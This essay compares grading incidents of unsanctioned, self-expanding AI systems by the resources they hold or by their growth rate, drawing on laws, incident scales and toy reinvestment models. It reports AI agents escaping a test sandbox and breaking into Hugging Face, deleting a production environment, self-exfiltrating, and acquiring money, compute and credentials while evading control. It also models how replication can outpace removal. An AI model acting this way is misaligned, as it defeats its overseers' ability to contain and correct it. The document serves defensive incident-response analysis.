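# Grading autonomous AI incidents by resources held or by growth rate

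## What is graded, and the terms used

AI systems sometimes act outside what their developers or operators authorized, and in doing so may gain resources such as money, computing power, copies of themselves or passwords to other people's machines. Someone, such as a security team at an AI company, a cloud provider or a government emergency office, then has to judge how serious the incident is. They usually assign it a grade, which is a level on a scale that other people can act on without knowing the details. Nuclear regulators and emergency services have used such scales for decades, but the scales for AI incidents are new, and people still disagree about what they should measure. Two candidates are the amount of resources the system controls now and how fast that amount is growing.

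Two invented incidents show how grading by resources held and grading by growth rate can give opposite rankings. System A holds $10 million and doubles its holdings every 90 days, while System B holds $10,000 and doubles every 3 days. Both run without authorization, and a duty officer has only one response team to send. A holds a thousand times more than B, but B is growing thirty times faster. A is also currently gaining more dollars per day, about $77,000 against B's $2,300. Which incident deserves the higher grade depends on what the officer wants the grade for and on facts these figures leave out, such as how much either system would need before nobody could stop it, how soon anyone can act, and whether B can keep growing at this rate.

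### Systems that act without authorization

An unsanctioned AI system is an AI system acting outside what its developer or operator authorized, whatever the cause. The definition does not depend on motive. In July 2026 an agent running on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Headlines called the agent "rogue". Experts who spoke to Scientific American objected to the word because it suggests rebellion or malice, and the agent had been trying to get a result on a cybersecurity benchmark. A security team cannot settle questions of motive in the first hours of an incident, and it does not need to, because the intruder is on the server whether it got there through a hidden goal, an over-literal reading of a task or someone's configuration mistake.

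An incident's cause matters more when responders choose a countermeasure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial incidents, in which the system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as groups of AI agents interacting too fast for human oversight. For adversarial incidents, the paper recommends measures that escalate step by step and stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. For accidental ones, it recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market plunges.

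The research organization METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the narrower term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in that period, though not a highly robust one. An unsanctioned system may also be one that people installed themselves and can see. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a defence ministry's logistics agent that has legitimate access to procurement, transport and budgets, and begins to reroute supplies based on its own threat assessments.

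### What such a system can hold

A system's holdings, or stock, are the resources it controls at a given moment. The five kinds that come up most often are money, computing power, running copies, credentials and access, and people working for it. Published lists differ a little. Bollinger and colleagues count compute, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. RepliBench, a set of tests built in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides self-replication into four abilities: getting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), installing them on new machines, finding the money or compute to run the copies, and keeping access to those machines while evading human control.

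Money is the easiest resource to count and to convert into others. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources, because it trades so readily for goods and services. Computing power is harder to count, since a system can own chips, hijack them or rent them. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent with no chips and no copy of its own weights could keep running by buying access to models from commercial providers under a pseudonym. Running copies can work in parallel, while a copy dormant on a disk does no work but may let the system survive a shutdown. Credentials can't be meaningfully added up, because one administrator's key to a cloud provider may be worth more than ten thousand email passwords. People may work for a system because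 it pays them, deceives them or persuades them.

An agent can convert one kind of holding into another. In a scenario that Bollinger and colleagues sketch, an agent uses compromised credentials to place copies of itself on outside cloud machines, then pays for more computing power with cryptocurrency earned by reporting software flaws for rewards. Because holdings can be converted in this way, a single dollar figure is a convenient way to describe Systems A and B. It works badly for the ministry's logistics agent, which owns no money but has enormous access on the first day. That access may never grow.

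Nor do larger holdings always make a system more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition under which more is at least never worse. Suppose the set of plans open to a system expands from Π₁ to Π₂, and every old plan remains available, at the same value and no extra cost. Writing V for the expected value of a plan, judged by the system's objective, and sup for the highest value the system can reach or approach:

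sup V over Π₂ ≥ sup V over Π₁

The result is close to trivial, but its conditions are useful because acquiring resources in practice tends to break them. Acquisition takes time, changes the surroundings and provokes a response. A thief who steals $1 million but sets off a bank's fraud alarm can end up worse off than before. The resources a system holds are therefore evidence, though sometimes poor evidence, of what it could do.

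### Stock, flow and growth

A stock is an amount at a moment, such as $1,000 on Monday morning. A flow is a change per unit of time, such as $100 a day. The growth rate, written r, is the flow divided by the stock: the proportional increase in holdings per unit of time. If r stays constant, holdings after t days are

H(t) = H₀ × e^(rt)

where H₀ is the starting amount, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r, or roughly 0.693/r.

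Two more invented systems each start with $1,000. The first does paid work online and makes a profit of $100 a day, regardless of how much money it has. The second spends its earnings on running more copies of itself, which also earn money, and its holdings double every 10 days, so r is 0.0693 per day.

| Day | Steady inflow: holdings | Steady inflow: growth rate per day | Reinvestment: holdings | Reinvestment: growth rate per day |
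|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 10% | $1,000 | 6.9% |
| 10 | $2,000 | 5% | $2,000 | 6.9% |
| 20 | $3,000 | 3.3% | $4,000 | 6.9% |
| 30 | $4,000 | 2.5% | $8,000 | 6.9% |
| 60 | $7,000 | 1.4% | $64,000 | 6.9% |

On day 10 the two hold the same amount, so a grade based on stock would not separate them. A grade based on growth would have done worse on day 0, when the steady earner has the higher rate. After that, the steady earner's r falls because it adds the same $100 to an ever larger pile. Its first doubling takes 10 days, its second 20 and its third 40. The reinvesting system's r stays constant, so every doubling takes 10 days. A grader cannot tell from a single reading of the growth rate which of these patterns is under way.

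Proportional growth requires holdings that produce more holdings. Bollinger and colleagues expect this in AI systems, because an agent with more computing power becomes more capable, and a more capable agent is presumably better at getting computing power. Saturation is the slowing of growth as the available supply of a resource runs out, for instance when a cloud provider has no idle chips left to steal or rent. Defenders can also slow growth by shutting down or seizing holdings, and the removal rate is the share they remove per unit of time. If defenders remove 5% a day from the reinvesting system, its net growth rate falls from 6.9% to 1.9% a day, and its doubling time rises from 10 days to about 36.

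### Loss of control and the time left to act

The worst outcome of an incident is called loss of control, a term with several competing definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead uses "no clear path to regaining control", as did the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report's newer wording is more useful for grading, because whether a path is clear depends partly on what people happen to know at the time, while they can at least try to estimate the cost, which will usually rise as a system acquires more resources. Gruetzemacher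 builds a framework on the newer definition's distinction between extremely costly and impossible cases, in which the former call for a response plan and the latter can only be addressed by work done beforehand.

The critical level is the amount of holdings at which the system can no longer be stopped, or can be stopped only with unacceptable losses. The intervention window is the time left before holdings reach the critical level. The response delay is the time from the start of the incident, or from a stated later point such as detection, until countermeasures take effect. Projected holdings are what the system is expected to hold when countermeasures can first take effect. If the response delay is longer than the intervention window, countermeasures take effect only after holdings have reached the critical level.

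All this treats loss of control as a line that a system crosses. Bollinger and colleagues trace that view to the founding literature of AI safety. They prefer to treat loss of control as a matter of degree, partly because people use the term both for a chatbot that gets past a guardrail and for a superintelligent agent seizing resources around the world. The choice affects what a grade should measure. If there is a line, the time left before a system reaches it seems to be the important number, which is a strong reason to grade by growth rate. If control is lost gradually, the resources a system already holds are part of the loss.

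### Severity and urgency

Severity is how much harm an incident has done or the system could do. Urgency is how soon people must act for the action to work. Emergency managers already distinguish the two, as in OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a standard format for public warnings.

An incident can do serious harm with little risk of growth, or the reverse. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine bug fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The outage did real harm, but once the service was back there was no growing system to contain. Gruetzemacher describes the opposite case, a "self-exfiltration window", in which a highly capable system has just gained independence and has not yet built any backup infrastructure.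 The system may have done no damage so far, and for a short time it still depends on computers that defenders can identify.

As a first approximation, stock measures severity and growth rate measures urgency, but urgency also depends on how close a system is to the critical level and how long a response takes. A system just below the critical level is urgent even if it grows slowly, and a fast-growing system that started from almost nothing may be unable to do harm for months. System B's 3-day doubling time therefore does not establish urgency without a critical level and a response delay.

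### Three uses of a grade

The first use is to record harm. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, classes the July event as an incident because unauthorized access directly harmed property and the AI ecosystem. The explanation, which an AI system wrote, does not consider how much the agent came to control or how quickly. This is defensible for a record of harm, because the people who compile it are describing damage and can wait until the facts are in. A growth rate would add little unless the growth itself hurt someone.

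A grade that triggers a response must be assigned early, from partial data, and must reflect what will happen if nobody acts. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 study by the Institute for Security and Technology, the purpose of watching for indicators is to intervene in time. At its highest level, 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain, so most of the warning has to come from the lower levels. Gruetzemacher ties three severity classes to the measures an incident would justify. Class 0 allows measures up to isolating a single facility. Class 1 allows authorities to shut down computing clusters or cut networks. Class 2 means emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, with collateral damage that would probably reach billions of people. A false alarm at that level would itself be a catastrophe, and Gruetzemacher considers automatic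 triggers generally unsuitable there. A trigger therefore needs a forward-looking measure, which favours growth rate, but the measure must also withstand a few days of noisy data, which favours resources held.

Nuclear safety offers a precedent for separating these two uses. The *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, from the United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, is meant for telling the public how significant an event was. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below, and covers some events in which safeguards failed but nobody was hurt. The IAEA warns against using it to trigger emergency action or to compare the safety performance of facilities or countries.

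The remaining use of grades, comparing incidents over time, requires a measure that stays the same from year to year. The simplest is a count of incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with chatbots and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first. A rising count may mean that incidents are becoming more common or that people are sharing more transcripts, but it doesn't show whether the typical incident is becoming worse. Dollars held and days to double would work better, provided that graders measure them the same way each time. Grades based on the cost of regaining control are less suited to this use because that cost falls as defences improve. Two systems that behave identically and seize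 the same hundred servers two years apart could therefore receive different grades.

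## Grading by what the system holds now

A grade based on holdings would give those two seizures the same level, because the system held a hundred servers both times. The designers of such a grade first choose which resource to count. They then convert different kinds of holdings into one unit, usually money, or express them as a share of the world's total. Finally, they set the thresholds at which the grade goes up.

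On an invented scale, Level 1 might begin at $10,000 and each later level at ten times the one before, so that Level 4 begins at $10 million. System B, which holds $10,000, gets Level 1, and System A gets Level 4. Steps of ten are coarse, but they suit a quantity that responders can only estimate, because an error of a factor of two will usually leave the grade unchanged. The choice of price can make a bigger difference. If a hijacked server rents for $1,000 a month and costs $30,000 to buy, using the purchase price instead of a month's rent multiplies its value by 30, which is more than the step between levels.

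Measuring a system's resources as a share of the world total avoids having to price them and adjusts for growth in supply. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles while a system keeps the same 10,000, its share halves. That is reasonable if the grade is meant to compare the system with the people defending against it, who have presumably bought chips too, but it is misleading as a measure of harm, because 10,000 chips can still run at least as many copies of the system as before.

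### Thresholds in law

Most current incident laws measure accumulated harm, and resources matter only indirectly. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

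Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident qualify:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
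- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. A model that copied its weights onto a thousand rented servers would not meet the weights or loss-of-control clauses unless somebody got hurt. If System A had earned its $10 million, there would be no loss to count. Even if it had stolen all of the money, the owner's loss of property would be 1% of the billion-dollar threshold.

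The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in *Article 3*, has no numerical threshold. It covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems but did not change this definition.

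The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms come closer to grading what an intruder holds. They belong to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). An incident is major if it affects critical services and an intruder has gained malicious, unauthorized access that may lead to data losses. Without such access, it is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds from a list that includes:

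- more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime for critical functions
- an impact in two or more EU member states
- costs and losses that exceed €100,000 or are likely to

The list also covers data losses and damage to reputation. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause and together meet the test.

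The access rule does not measure how much access the intruder has. The regulation's preamble explains that any intrusion may have serious consequences even if nobody knows its effects yet. The client threshold combines a share with an absolute number. An outage at a large bank could affect a great many people but fewer than 10% of its clients, so the Commission added the figure of 100,000 clients. A scale for AI systems could do the same with chips, for instance by raising the grade at 1% of the world's supply or 10,000 chips, whichever came first.

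### A test on ten incidents

Whether rules like these catch the incidents they are meant to catch is a separate matter. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a framework of eight criteria and ran ten incidents through it. Each incident ends up in one of three classes: escalate, which means that it needs international coordination; alert, which calls for support or shared information; or discard, which means no international response. Assessors apply the criteria in order:

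1. **AI causation.** Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did the incident involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, exfiltration of model weights, or loss of developer control? If so, assessors escalate it without waiting for harm.
4. **Pattern detection.** Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors treat them as a cluster.
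5. **Harm.** Does the harm belong to a recognized category, and is it severe (Level 4) or catastrophic (Level 5)?
6. **Spread across borders.** Do several countries have to work together to contain the incident?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will lasting damage in one country cause problems in others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

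| Incident | Result | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Met the immediate-escalation criterion |
| Grok users made non-consensual sexualized images | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at peak |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | 1.5 million access tokens and about 35,000 email addresses |
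| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unidentified |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
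| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Cluster of related incidents |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time |

The framework worked best on incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an identifiable role for AI. The Moltbook case is the most useful one for grading by holdings. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at severity 2 to 3, and the potential harm, had someone exploited the data, at 4 to 5. An AI system that copied the tokens in the database would have held 1.5 million credentials before it hurt anyone, and a grade based on harm would have stayed low. The case was covered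 by the near-miss criterion, but only as an alert.

The framework does not measure the resources an AI system controls, and they were not among the 27 candidate dimensions its designers considered. The immediate-escalation criterion comes closest, since a system can hold stolen weights, but that criterion is either met or not. Propagation velocity was a candidate, but Gomez and colleagues folded it into the cross-border criterion, reasoning that speed affects urgency but does not by itself decide whether to escalate. They list three conditions that together justify acting before harm occurs: a narrow intervention window, a high probability of severe, irreversible harm, and the absence of anyone who can see both the cause and the damage. However, assessors check the incident against a fixed list and never estimate the window.

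The paper identifies four patterns in current rules that cause under-detection. Rules require confirmed harm even where the danger comes earlier, as with stolen weights under SB 53. (Gomez and colleagues include property damage among the qualifying harms, citing the law's chapter on employee reports, but the definition that governs developers' reports covers only death and bodily injury.) Rules also assess incidents one at a time, so thousands of minor deepfakes are never counted together. Some legal thresholds are impractical to test, such as the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, which a developer would have to translate into signs visible in its own data. Rules built around discrete events also don't fit what the paper calls standing conditions, which are continuous harms across a large population with no clear start or end.

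Ongoing harms permanently meet the framework's cross-border criteria. Escalating every time would make the alarm uninformative, but never escalating would let the harm go unnoticed. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution instead, much as banks compare fraud losses with a baseline. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and then set tolerances, such as a spike above the baseline or a sustained rise. Rate here means how often harm occurs across a population, not the growth rate *r* of one system's holdings. A steady 500 cases a week would not set off the alarm, but a jump to 800 might. A threshold on holdings raises the same escalation problem when a system stays above it for years without growing. Gomez and colleagues concede that too few AI incidents have been recorded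 so far to establish reliable baselines.

The test is limited evidence because it covered only ten incidents, the authors were judging their own framework, and other assessors might have graded differently. The paper reports that the deepfake and chatbot cases escalated at the severity gate once assessors grouped the individual harms, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category. More importantly here, none of the ten incidents involved an AI system accumulating resources for itself. The results support grading before harm occurs, but they can't show whether holdings or growth rate would be the better basis.

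### Severity, persistence and warning levels

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, use two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting whatever it has already set in motion. The authors reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic impact. They then placed each scenario on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0, for $1 of damage, to 100, for $550 trillion:

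score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Events below about $1.4 billion, or 62 points, are "Deviation", which causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The dollar figure is a threshold the US government set in 2011 for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are "Bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. The other four end in human extinction and are "Strict" loss of control.

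An AI system's holdings ought to count on the persistence axis, since copies on thousands of machines are harder to shut down than one. Stix and colleagues found persistence too difficult to estimate separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. They think the two are close to equivalent for these scenarios, but using one estimate means the second axis adds no information. A system that had spread to thousands of machines but had so far damaged nothing would score close to zero on both. Stix and colleagues recognize the general difficulty, calling loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" in which the decisive moment may pass before there is any damage to measure.

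The formula can also score holdings, although it was not designed for that. System B's $10,000 scores 27 points and System A's $10 million scores 47. Every doubling adds about two points, so growth at a constant percentage rate plots as a straight line on this scale. System A takes 90 days to gain two points, while System B takes three days.

The Institute for Security and Technology lists unauthorized resource acquisition as one of seven indicators of loss of control, which also include deception and self-preservation. It covers an AI system's attempts to reach restricted tools or networks, gain elevated permissions, recruit people through manipulation, or move data out to build a lasting foothold elsewhere. Defenders can look for unusual software requests, unexpected network connections and odd requests for permission.

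The institute's warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicators, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. At Level 2, isolated incidents have occurred in real use. Level 3 applies when several incidents show a consistent pattern, or when two indicators occur together in one system. The signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has fundamentally broken down and the harm is large-scale.

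No level specifies an amount of resources or a numerical rate. Level 3 comes closest, describing behaviours that appear with "greater frequency, sophistication, or coordination". The levels mostly describe how common and serious warning signs have become across the field, so they are a poor guide to a single incident. One system that rents servers without permission is an isolated production incident, Level 2, whether it has ten servers or ten thousand. The institute also warns that AI systems act faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels there may be too little time to intervene after detection.

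### Why present holdings matter

None of these schemes grades an incident by the amount a system holds, but there is a good case for doing so. Holdings limit the damage a system can do today. With $10,000, System B can't rent the computing power or pay the people that System A can, however much it might grow next month. Holdings limit damage least tightly for access, where a scale has to grade credentials by what they open and ignore how many there are.

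Auditors can also check holdings after the event. Bank records, cloud invoices and server logs show what a system controlled on a given day, and two teams working from the same records should reach similar figures. Under DORA, firms likewise calculate losses from the data they have, estimate the rest, and use logs to date an incident that began before anyone noticed it. A growth rate requires at least two readings of the holdings, and an error in either one affects the result. Both kinds of grade miss any resources the system has hidden.

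The third argument is that larger holdings are harder to remove. A response team can usually clean a certain number of machines a day, regardless of the total. Suppose a team can clean 50 a day and the system's machines increase by 10% a day. At 400 machines, the system adds 40 a day and the total shrinks, but at 600 it adds 60 and the total grows. The tipping point is 500 machines, or 50 divided by 0.10. This is a strong argument for a threshold based on holdings, because the same growth rate is manageable below 500 machines and unmanageable above it. But the threshold also depends on the growth rate. If the machines increased by 20% a day, the tipping point would be 250.

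### Late alarms and low thresholds

The main objection to a stock threshold is that it gives late warning when a system's resources grow in proportion to what it already holds. Suppose the critical level is $1 billion and the alarm goes off at $100 million. A system that started with almost nothing and earned a fixed sum each day would set off the alarm about a tenth of the way through the time it took to reach the critical level, leaving nine tenths in which to act. System B, which starts at $10,000 and doubles every three days, would set off the alarm after about 40 days and reach the critical level about 10 days later, too soon for a response that took two weeks.

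Lowering the threshold gives earlier warning, but it also catches more incidents that would never have become dangerous. Each tenfold cut adds 3.3 doublings of warning, which is about 10 days for a system like B and 299 days for one like A. How many more incidents it catches depends on how common small incidents are compared with large ones, which nobody knows for unsanctioned AI systems. The illustrative table below assumes that there are ten times as many incidents above any given amount as above ten times that amount, and that one a year reaches $100 million.

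| Alarm threshold | Warning if holdings double every 3 days | Warning if holdings double every 90 days | Alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 days | 299 days | 1 |
| $10 million | 20 days | 598 days | 10 |
| $1 million | 30 days | 897 days | 100 |
| $100,000 | 40 days | 1,196 days | 1,000 |
| $10,000 | 50 days | 1,495 days | 10,000 |

Under this assumption, each tenfold cut in the threshold adds a fixed amount of warning time but multiplies the number of alarms by ten. Lowering the threshold from $100 million to $10,000 would give responders 40 more days of warning about the fast system, but it would also produce 10,000 times as many alarms. Most of those alarms would concern systems that were growing slowly, had stopped growing or were easy to shut down.

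DORA gives some idea of what low thresholds produce in practice. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, more than nine a day, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The direct impact on clients and transactions was generally limited. Only 10% of the reported incidents had to do with cybersecurity, according to *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*, from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA. The rest were not strictly false alarms, because the rules are meant to capture ordinary technical failures too, but a supervisor looking for intruders would have had to set them aside.

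Supervisors can tolerate that because each alarm requires a report and some staff time. The measures in Gruetzemacher's higher incident classes, such as shutting down computing clusters, are far more disruptive, and no authority could order them several times a day. A low threshold on holdings is therefore practical if crossing it leads only to an investigation.

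## Grading by how fast holdings grow

An investigator who received a thousand such alarms a year would need to pick out the few small systems likely to become large, and the obvious way to do that is by growth rate. A scale based on growth works much like one based on holdings, but its levels are ranges of doubling time. On another invented scale, Level 1 might cover systems that take more than 100 days to double, Level 2 those that take 30 to 100 days, Level 3 those that take 10 to 30, and Level 4 anything faster. System A, which doubles every 90 days, gets Level 2, and System B, which doubles every 3, gets Level 4. On the scale based on holdings, A got Level 4 and B got Level 1.

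A doubling time is a useful description only if a system's holdings grow roughly in proportion to their current size. Whether they do depends on where the growth comes from.

### A model of reinvestment and removal

The simplest source of proportional growth is a system that spends its copies' earnings on more copies. The following model is illustrative and doesn't come from a published proposal. It has five quantities:

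- *e*, what each running copy earns per day (not the mathematical constant in the earlier formula for H(t))
- *c*, what each copy costs to run per day
- *k*, the cost of setting up a new copy
- *f*, the share of profit that the system spends on new copies
- *d*, the removal rate, here the share of copies that defenders shut down per day

Each copy makes a profit of e − c per day. The system spends f(e − c) of that on expansion, which pays for f(e − c)/k new copies. Subtracting the share that defenders remove gives the growth rate:

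r = f(e − c)/k − d

Suppose each copy earns $60 a day and costs $50 to run, a new copy costs $300, and the system reinvests all its profit. With 100 copies, it makes $1,000 a day in profit and buys 3.33 more, so it grows by 3.33% a day and doubles in about 21 days. A single copy needs 30 days to earn the price of another, but the system doubles sooner because the new copies also earn money.

| Removal rate per day | Net growth per day | Time to double or halve | Copies after 60 days, starting from 100 |
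|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +3.33% | Doubles in 21 days | 739 |
| 2% | +1.33% | Doubles in 52 days | 223 |
| 3% | +0.33% | Doubles in 208 days | 122 |
| 4% | −0.67% | Halves in 104 days | 67 |

The break-even removal rate is 3.33% a day. Near that rate, small changes in the defenders' effort have large effects. Raising the removal rate from 2% to 3% quadruples the doubling time, and raising it to 4% turns growth into decline. Defenders in this example could win by catching only one copy in 25 each day, as long as they kept it up for months.

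The growth rate is also very sensitive to earnings and costs, because profit is a small difference between two larger numbers. If earnings rise from $60 to $65, profit rises by half and the doubling time falls from 21 days to 14. If earnings fall to $50, growth stops. A system that runs on hijacked servers pays no rent. With c = 0 and the other figures unchanged, it would grow by 20% a day and double in about 3.5 days, nearly as fast as System B. Defenders who can't find the copies may therefore still be able to slow the system by cutting its income, for instance by getting a freelance platform to close the accounts it sells its work through.

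The model assumes that new copies earn money immediately. If each one took 10 days to start earning, the doubling time without removal would be about 27 days. A more serious simplification is the constant removal rate, which requires defenders to remove more copies each day as the system grows. For the team that can clean only 50 machines a day, the tipping point against this system would be 1,500 copies.

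Some kinds of holdings don't fit the model at all. A stolen administrator key might give a system access to a thousand machines in one afternoon. The growth rate for that afternoon would be enormous, but it wouldn't help predict what happens the next day.

### Four shapes of growth

Growth stays proportional only while earnings, costs and removal stay the same. Consider four more invented systems, each with 100 copies and no removal. All four are adding copies at 3.33 a day when a grader first measures them, so all four have a growth rate of 3.33% and an apparent doubling time of 21 days. They then develop differently:

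- The linear system keeps adding 3.33 copies a day, because a fixed outside income pays for them.
- The exponential system reinvests a constant profit per copy, as in the model.
- The logistic system saturates at 1,000 copies, because its copies compete for the same paid work. Every extra 100 copies lower the daily earnings of each copy by $1.11, until earnings only cover running costs.
- The last system grows faster than exponentially, because its copies become more profitable as their number increases. Its growth rate doubles with every sixteenfold increase in copies.

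| Shape | Copies after *t* days | Days from 100 to 200 | Days from 200 to 400 | Days from 400 to 800 | Copies on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 3.33t | 30 | 60 | 120 | 400 |
| Exponential | 100 × 2^(t/20.8) | 21 | 21 | 21 | 2,009 |
| Logistic | 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 2^(−t/18.7)) | 22 | 26 | 48 | 757 |
| Faster than exponential | 100 / (1 − t/120)⁴ | 19 | 16 | 14 | 25,600 |

Only the exponential system has a constant doubling time. A grader who assumed that all four systems grew exponentially would expect each to have about 2,000 copies by day 90.

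That forecast is five times too high for the linear system. Later readings instead make the incident look as if it is winding down. By day 90 the grade has dropped from Level 3 to Level 2, although the system is still adding 3.33 copies a day.

The logistic system is hard to tell from the exponential one at first. On day 30 it has 252 copies and the exponential system has 272, a difference that an imperfect count could easily miss. By day 120 it has about 900 copies but is growing by only 0.35% a day, so it gets its lowest grade, Level 1, when it is largest. The grader might also conclude that someone has contained it, although it has only run out of paying customers. If the copies learned to do another kind of work, growth could start again from about 900 copies.

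With faster-than-exponential growth, the first forecast is too low by a factor of almost 13. On day 60 the system has 1,600 copies and an apparent doubling time of 10.4 days. A new forecast from those figures gives about 11,800 copies on day 90, still less than half the true number. The underlying change is modest, with each copy's daily earnings rising from $60 to $70 by day 60 and $90 by day 90. The formula gives an infinite number of copies on day 120, so something, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow growth before then.

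AI research may already be growing this way. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a loop in which better models speed up researchers, who build better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation from recent progress at Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year. But Cotra adds that each improvement takes more effort to find than the last, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. This evidence is about a company with thousands of chips for experiments. An unsanctioned system might have no way to improve its own model, but it could still become more profitable as it grew, for example by finding cheaper servers.

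### Rate thresholds in developers' frameworks

AI developers already use rates of progress as thresholds for dangerous research ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to severe harm. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. A model can reach Critical by being a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. It can also qualify through a lagging indicator, by producing a generational improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That would be about four weeks, and the pace must be sustainable for several months. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has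 specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was still applying the framework a few weeks later, in September 2026, when it classed a model as Critical for cybersecurity for the first time, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, criticizes both Critical indicators for self-improvement as too late and impossible to measure. Under the lagging indicator, for example, if "several months" means three, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before the threshold was met. The post proposes halting when models reach a time horizon of two months on METR's measure, meaning that they succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. This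 would replace the rate with a level of ability.

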